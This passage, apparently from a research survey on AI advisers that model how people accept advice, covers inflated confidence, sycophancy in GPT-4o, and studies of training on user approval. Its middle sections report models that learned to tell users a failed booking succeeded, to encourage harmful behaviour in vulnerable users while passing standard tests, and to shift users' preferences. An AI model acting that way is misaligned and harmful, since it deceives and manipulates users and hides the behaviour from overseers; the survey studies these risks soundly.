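The researchers then gave 50 Americans per task advice with either honest or inflated confidence. Inflated confidence led to more accurate answers in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with 100 people in Britain, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement was significant when they combined the data from the two countries (p = 0.009).

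The benefit depends on the adviser being more accurate than the person. The adviser was right on 90% of the paintings, compared with 64% for people alone, so most of the extra persuasion moved people toward the correct answer. The gains were smaller for sarcasm and income, where the adviser was right 78% of the time. Inflated confidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and participants got no feedback that could have shown them the confidence was inflated.

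Overstating confidence can also do harm when a decision depends on the probability itself. Suppose a doctor performs a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 20%, and the adviser is 70% sure that a lesion is harmless. With α = β = 1, the adviser says it is 86% sure. The doctor then sees a 14% chance of cancer instead of 30% and skips a biopsy they would otherwise have performed. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead people and say it is not suitable for practical use.

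### If the person finds out

The argument for misleading advice is that participants in these experiments earned higher profits or were more accurate with it than with honest advice. Misleading people also took less effort than teaching them why the honest advice was right. Levy and Sarne found that none of their advisers, including the honest one, improved the offers people had in mind before seeing the advice.

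One objection to the gradual method is that people use information for purposes the adviser didn't plan for, as the doctor does. Another is that the method depends on concealment. Levy and Sarne's advisers introduced every offer with "The best advice I can give you is", which was untrue in the early rounds of the gradual method. Someone who knew this would correct for it or stop listening.

The risk of discovery can make honest advice better in the long run, even when shaded advice gains more per round. Suppose people accept 40% of honest recommendations, each worth 1, and 60% of shaded recommendations, each worth 0.9. The average gain per round is 0.40 for honest advice and 0.54 for shaded advice. If people discover the shading, they accept only 10% of all later advice, even if it is honest. At a discount factor of 0.99, honesty is better if the chance of discovery is more than about 0.5%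 per round. At 0.9, the threshold is about 5%. The incentive to mislead people is therefore strongest in short relationships, as with Guo and colleagues' robot at its last building.

None of the three experiments measured what happens after discovery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines discussions among chatbot users. Some who had concluded that a chatbot was flattering them stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. This shows that discovery can reduce trust, but not how often it does.

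One test for manipulation is whether the advice would still work if the person knew how the adviser chose it. In the two-step task, an adviser can recommend going left and explain that going right is better only if the person also chooses correctly at the next turn. An adviser that stays silent about routine decisions can also explain why. But a robot that said "I am recommending the wrong option because you will do the opposite" would defeat its own plan. Advice that passes this test isn't necessarily good for the person. The drug company's software in the earlier example passes, but the doctor gains nothing from it.

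### When approval is the reward

The advisers above aimed to improve the person's results, but rewarding acceptance removes that aim. In the earlier example, the adviser is right 90% of the time, and a person who accepts half of its recommendations is right 75% of the time. With two options and independent errors, the person's final choice matches the recommendation 79% of the time. If the adviser instead predicts what the person is about to do and recommends that, the match rate rises to 100%, but the person's accuracy falls to the 60% they achieve alone.

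Language models do something similar when they agree with whatever the user says, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it was flattering them. OpenAI later said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, one of several changes that together may have caused the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users in trials had rated it well.

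Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people's ratings favour accurate assistants. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as an objective assistant and as two sycophantic ones, and compared these with its default behaviour. They first measured each version's accuracy on factual questions when a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. The objective version was right 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the more sycophantic version 9%.

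About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the assistants. They rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default version. The sycophantic versions got about the same ratings as the default. Training a model on such ratings would push it away from the most accurate version, and the ratings would not show how much accuracy it had lost. However, participants had little opportunity to catch factual errors in these tasks, and there was no significant difference between assistants in how often participants changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails.

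Training a model further on users' approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users could not see the error and gave low ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

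In another task, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does so in real products.

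### Advice that changes what the person wants

An adviser can also earn approval by changing the person's standards. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is trained to make her satisfied in the future. It learns that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than urging her to eat well, so she ends up content but unhealthy.

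Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ to the MDP for everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ, and with it the reward function R_θ. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates this, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure has a reward of 100. The total is 0 after two rounds and 100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's approval in each round will therefore convert him if it plans for at least three rounds.

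Trust models do not have this problem, because trust affects what the person accepts but not how the modeller scores the results. When θ can change, the modeller has to decide which value of θ to use for scoring.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does with Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob's in each round | Converts him if it plans for three or more rounds |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if there is only one round |
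| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one |
| Every version of Bob has to do at least as well as with no system | Does nothing |

The last rule is the safest, but it can rule out useful help whenever one possible version of the person would object. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in total and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

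Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with influence that people come to regret, such as misleading headlines that win a click today and lose readers later. But Bob never regrets his conversion, so longer planning makes it more attractive. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for permanent changes between two sets of preferences. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward than the old ones, a system that adds up approval across rounds will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

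### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Rewarding outcomes instead of acceptance removes the incentive to echo the person. A booking assistant whose reward depended on whether the ticket existed would gain nothing by lying about it. But Guo and colleagues' robot lied in order to maximise outcomes. Rewarding outcomes also leaves open whether the outcome that counts is Alice's health or her contentment.

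Barring false recommendations would address the robot's behavior directly, and it reduces accuracy less if the adviser may stay silent, which the robot could not do because it had to recommend something at every building. In the two-option example, a person left alone is right 60% of the time. An honest adviser can therefore achieve 60% by saying nothing to someone who does the opposite of what it recommends, compared with 70% for lying. If the adviser doesn't know how the person refuses, lying has the highest expected accuracy only if the adviser is more than 64% sure that the person does the opposite. Honest advice is best if that probability is below 29%, and silence is best in between.

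People can be misled without false statements. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Models trained to advise on risky behaviour learned to leave out its bad consequences. Adding standard safety training data did little to reduce the therapy model's harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the mix, though it improved scores on the standard tests.

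Limiting what the adviser may model about the person would make it harder to target the most vulnerable. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share, whereas a conversation with a user reveals that user's own weaknesses. But removing explicit labels is not enough, because their model still found the vulnerable users when nothing in the descriptions called them gullible. An adviser can also mislead people without personal data. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same confidence formula for everyone, and the lie about the booking works on anyone who cannot see the error.

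Such limits also prevent useful adaptation. For example, De Peuter and Kaski's adviser helped simulated managers more when it inferred each one's bias. If advisers could not use response models at all, they could give only task-optimal advice, which can be worse than no advice for someone who often refuses it, as in the earlier treatment example.

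## Do people respond as the models assume?

Suppose a doctor accepts half of an adviser's recommendations. The simplest response rule assumes that the doctor is as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a right one, and as likely to accept the hundredth as the first. It also assumes that other doctors behave the same way, and that a doctor who refuses does what they would have done without advice. Experiments have contradicted all of these assumptions, but some are closer to the truth than others.

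### Do people accept right advice more often than wrong advice?

People do respond as the models assume, but only slightly. In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, covering about 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, those who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers explained these rates using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general. They concluded that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to accept advice overall.

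In 100 typical cases from these datasets, the person and the AI disagree in about 34. The AI is right in 21 of those and the person in 13. The table shows how many of the 34 would end with the right answer under different rules, calculated from these averages.

| Rule for disagreements | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 0% | 0% | 13.0 |
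| Accept at random, as often as people did overall | 29% | 29% | 15.3 |
| What people did | 34% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Same ability to judge advice, but no reluctance | 58% | 42% | 19.9 |
| Ask a second person who has not seen the advice | 71% | 53% | 21.0 |
| Always accept | 100% | 100% | 21.0 |

A model in which acceptance does not depend on quality would therefore underestimate the number of right answers by about two per 100 cases. This error is small enough that an adviser needing only a rough forecast of average accuracy could still use the model.

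In a method that Berger and colleagues call the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers tested this by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without advice. The tree was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. However, it needed the second person in 22–49% of cases. The averages in the table suggest that it is only about as accurate as always following the AI, so its main advantage is that a person approves every decision.

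How well people judge advice seems to depend on how good they are at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

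| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

If people accepted advice regardless of its quality, their accuracy with the AI's help could not exceed both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which it did. People classifying photographs of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the help of an AI that was itself 73% accurate. In the same experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the help of an AI that was also 73% accurate. Someone who accepted 78% of that AI's advice at random would also have reached 69%. A constant acceptance probability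 may therefore describe people reasonably well when they know little about the task, and badly when they know a lot.

The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments, and sampling error cannot explain most of the variation. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence had a significant effect overall. A reanalysis of the same literature, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests this may be because most of the studies gave people no feedback, such as the right answers, from which to learn how reliable the AI was. Explanations were associated with better results than either party achieved alone in studies that gave such feedback, and with worse results in studies that did not. The reanalysis compares different studies, so something else about them may explain the difference. Still, much of the evidence on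 advice comes from people who had little chance to learn from experience, whereas most sequential models are about such learning.

Most of this evidence also concerns older AI systems. The meta-analysis covers experiments published before July 2023, and the advice on hotel reviews in one of Berger and colleagues' datasets came from a support vector machine, a far simpler system than a language model. People may respond differently to a chatbot that can give arguments for its advice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues review studies of people working with language models in medicine in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*.

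### When does the person know more than the adviser?

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer where merchants could overrule software that recommended removing certain products from certain stores. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and let merchants decide in the rest. Merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations (a figure Grand-Clément and Pauphilet quote), and these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

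Overrides raised profits only for products whose sales were still growing. Software that relies on past sales has little data on a new product, but a merchant may know why customers have started buying it.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change the demand forecasts used by the stock software, but the software still did the stock calculation. Profitability was 4.92% higher with their changes than with full automation. Perhaps merchants do better when they correct a forecast than when they overrule a final decision, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

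Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele work out when such changes make a forecast more accurate. If the software's forecast is wrong by ε and the merchant changes it by η, the variance of the error becomes

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε,η).

The merchant's changes add var(η), so they reduce the variance only if cov(ε,η) is below −½ var(η). This means the changes must offset the software's errors often enough to make up for the noise they add.

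This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the software is always wrong by 10 units, half the time too high and half the time too low. A merchant who changes every forecast by 10 and picks the right direction 75% of the time removes the error in three cases out of four and doubles it in the other. The average squared error stays at 100, so by this measure the merchant's knowledge brings no improvement. If the merchant changed each forecast by only 5, the average squared error would fall to 75.

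The real merchants easily met the condition. Their changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the software's errors of −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance of the error by about 1,768. For growing products, the average squared error was 61% lower with the merchants' changes than without them. For established products, the changes made almost no difference to it.

However, merchants changed forecasts almost as often when it did not help as when it did. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins, but profits improved only for the high-margin products. Products in the top tenth by margin accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. An adviser could not have identified the valuable refusals from the refusal rate alone.

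Refusals may also reflect the wishes of someone outside the model. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at another large retailer, where managers improved on the software's forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when they gave in to outside pressure. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that some of this pressure came from independent store owners, who, according to managers, saw the software as a ploy to sell them more stock. In a model with only an adviser and a manager, these refusals would look like distrust of the adviser, though the manager might trust it completely.

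### Adjusting advice in Alibaba's warehouses

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested in the field whether predicting refusals leads to better advice. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses deviated from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages.

Sun and colleagues' new software predicted which orders workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the recommendations for those orders in advance. In a two-week experiment in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the new or the original software. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. For the orders that the new software targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, a relative reduction of 19.3%. Average packing time for these orders fell by 4.5%.

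The drop in packing time is more convincing than the drop in refusals. Software can reduce refusals simply by recommending what people were going to do anyway, but this would not by itself make them faster. The time saved suggests that workers had been losing time considering an unsuitable box and then finding another. In the adherence-aware MDP, refusing takes no time, so the model would not include this benefit.

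The predictions did not have to be very accurate. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the targeted orders as having more than a 50% chance of refusal. With the original software, workers switched to a larger box for only 29.5% of these orders, so the new software apparently overestimated the risk. Still, the orders it picked were about five times as likely as the average order to lead to a deviation.

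### Does trust explain changes in acceptance?

Acceptance can change even within a short session. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) uses data from 245 online workers who each judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI made a recommendation for each person and was right 15 times out of 20. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

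The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each person is always in one of a few unobserved states. It has three parts:

- The first gives the chance that a person starts in each trust state, based on their background and the first task.
- The second gives the chance of moving from one state to another, based on the current task and the result of the previous one.
- The third gives the chance of accepting a recommendation in each state, which also depends on the current task and the previous result.

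A model with three states scored best on a standard statistical criterion, and the researchers labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each accepted advice.

They fitted the model to four fifths of the participants and used it to predict the decisions of the rest. It predicted individual decisions better than all the alternatives they tried:

- always using the overall acceptance rate
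- logistic regression and two more flexible machine-learning methods
- a softmax rule in which people weigh the likely gain and loss from accepting
- a model with a single trust number that rises and falls by a fixed formula

The last of these sometimes matched the hidden-state model in predicting how many people would accept at each point in the session, but it was significantly worse at predicting what a particular person would do. A response rule that reproduces a group's average behaviour may therefore predict individual members' behaviour poorly.

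Part of the hidden-state model's advantage may come from using more history rather than from modeling trust. It estimates a person's state from all their earlier decisions, while the logistic regression used only the result of the previous task.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of their model to see which ones mattered. Predictions became significantly worse when the previous result could affect acceptance only by changing the person's trust state. This is evidence against models in which past results affect acceptance only through trust. However, the model has only three trust states, so a bad result might lower someone's trust without moving them from "medium" to "low". Any effect of that drop on acceptance would then appear in the model as a direct effect of the result. With a finer measure of trust, the direct effect might be unnecessary.

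The fitted model also suggests that correct advice mainly maintains existing trust. Among people with high trust who had accepted a recommendation, the chance of staying in that state was about 15 percentage points higher if the recommendation was right than if it was wrong. But correct advice did not make people who had accepted it more likely to move to a higher state of trust. Such a move was slightly more likely among people who had rejected correct advice and then found out that they were wrong. In Bhat and colleagues' model, by contrast, a success has the same effect on trust whether or not the person followed the advice.

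The stakes also had a small effect, with people 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to stay in the same trust state from one task to the next when the penalty was larger. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), which models people supervising a robot, the chance that a person relies on the robot depends on both the difficulty of the task and a hidden state of high or low trust. A single trust number can still be useful in such models if the response rule combines it with features of the task.

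Li and colleagues studied laypeople who received immediate feedback, and they acknowledge that their model may not suit other settings. Doctors often wait weeks to learn whether a recommendation was right. Acceptance can also change without feedback. In the abstention experiment, participants who considered themselves experts received no feedback but accepted less advice as the session went on.

### How much do people differ?

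If people differ in lasting ways, an adviser that plans for the average acceptance probability may choose the wrong advice, as in the earlier example where a quarter of people accepted everything and the rest accepted nothing. The 45 people in Bhat and colleagues' drone experiment fell into groups with quite different levels and patterns of trust. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) modelled several forms of AI assistance in a single framework and found that people with different cognitive styles respond differently to the same assistance.

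Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups according to their accuracy without advice. They found no systematic differences between the weakest and strongest groups in how they responded to advice, even though the weakest had the most to gain from accepting more of it. As a result, the weakest group missed the largest gain in accuracy. The confirmation tree was 8 percentage points more accurate than advice when it started with someone from the weakest group, compared with 3.2 points for the middle group and 1.9 for the strongest.

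An adviser therefore has to estimate a person's skill and their acceptance probability separately, because someone who needs help may refuse it. Dieckow and Murena's belief assistant does this by learning both α and the fallback policy.

### What do people do instead of following the advice?

The models assume that people who refuse advice return to their fallback policy. Experiments with only two options rarely show whether they do, but two field studies of more complicated decisions suggest that the assumption is too simple.

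*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) examines store managers whose software recommended when to order stock and how much. Managers often postponed recommended orders or rushed to place orders when the software recommended none. Placing a recommended order three days late falls between accepting the advice and ignoring it. A model that treats each day as a separate round would record three refusals and then, if the software repeated its recommendation, an acceptance. If the model also assumed that acceptances are independent, it would imply that the manager was as likely to order on the first day as on the fourth.

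The other study, *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, looked at salespeople who set prices for business customers of an aluminium retailer. The researchers built a model of each salesperson's own past pricing and then showed that salesperson the model's price. Profits on quotes with this advice were 11% higher than on quotes without it. If the fallback policy were a fixed rule, the advice would have changed nothing, because it matched what the salespeople usually did. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to consistency. The models left out whatever made a salesperson price similar orders differently from one day to the next.

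This result affects how a modeller should estimate a fallback policy. A model that replaces a person's varied past decisions with a single typical one will overestimate how well the person does after refusing advice. It will also leave out the benefit of recommending the typical decision, which the person may accept more easily than something new.

### Where have researchers tested the models?

Researchers can test a model of human responses by checking whether it predicts what people do, or whether an adviser that uses it gets better results. The two results do not always match. In the table-clearing study, the robot that took trust into account when planning achieved more, even though trust barely improved predictions of people's choices. Li and colleagues' model predicted choices well, but they did not use it to choose advice.

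The table shows the main families of models and where researchers have tested them. "Simulation" means the people were simulated too. Only Sun and colleagues ran a field test, and their software treated each package as a separate decision instead of planning over many rounds.

| Model family | Example | What it assumes about people | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant acceptance | Grand-Clément and Pauphilet | They accept with a fixed probability and otherwise use their fallback policy | Simulation |
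| Acceptance that varies with the advice | Chen and colleagues | Acceptance depends on the situation and recommendation, but not on experience | Simulation |
| Two-stage softmax choice | De Peuter and Kaski | They tend to switch if the recommended action looks better to them | Simulation |
| Trust-POMDP | Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues | One hidden level of trust carries the effect of experience | Online and laboratory: predictions and results |
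| Counts of successes and failures | Bhat and colleagues | Each success or failure adds a fixed amount to a running count | Experiment with people: predictions of trust ratings |
| Hidden trust states | Li and colleagues | Trust moves between a few levels, and the latest result also matters directly | Online: predictions |
| Engagement | *When not to help* | Unnecessary advice lowers acceptance, and the advice is always right | Simulation |
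| Memory of past costs | Azaria and colleagues | They judge advice by how well it has served them | Online: predictions and results |
| Learning from recommendations | Noti and colleagues | Their skill improves with use and never declines | Mathematical analysis |
| Information design | Kamenica and Gentzkow | They know the adviser's goal and respond rationally | Mathematical analysis |
| Predicted refusals | Sun and colleagues | Past behaviour shows which recommendations they are likely to refuse | Field: results |
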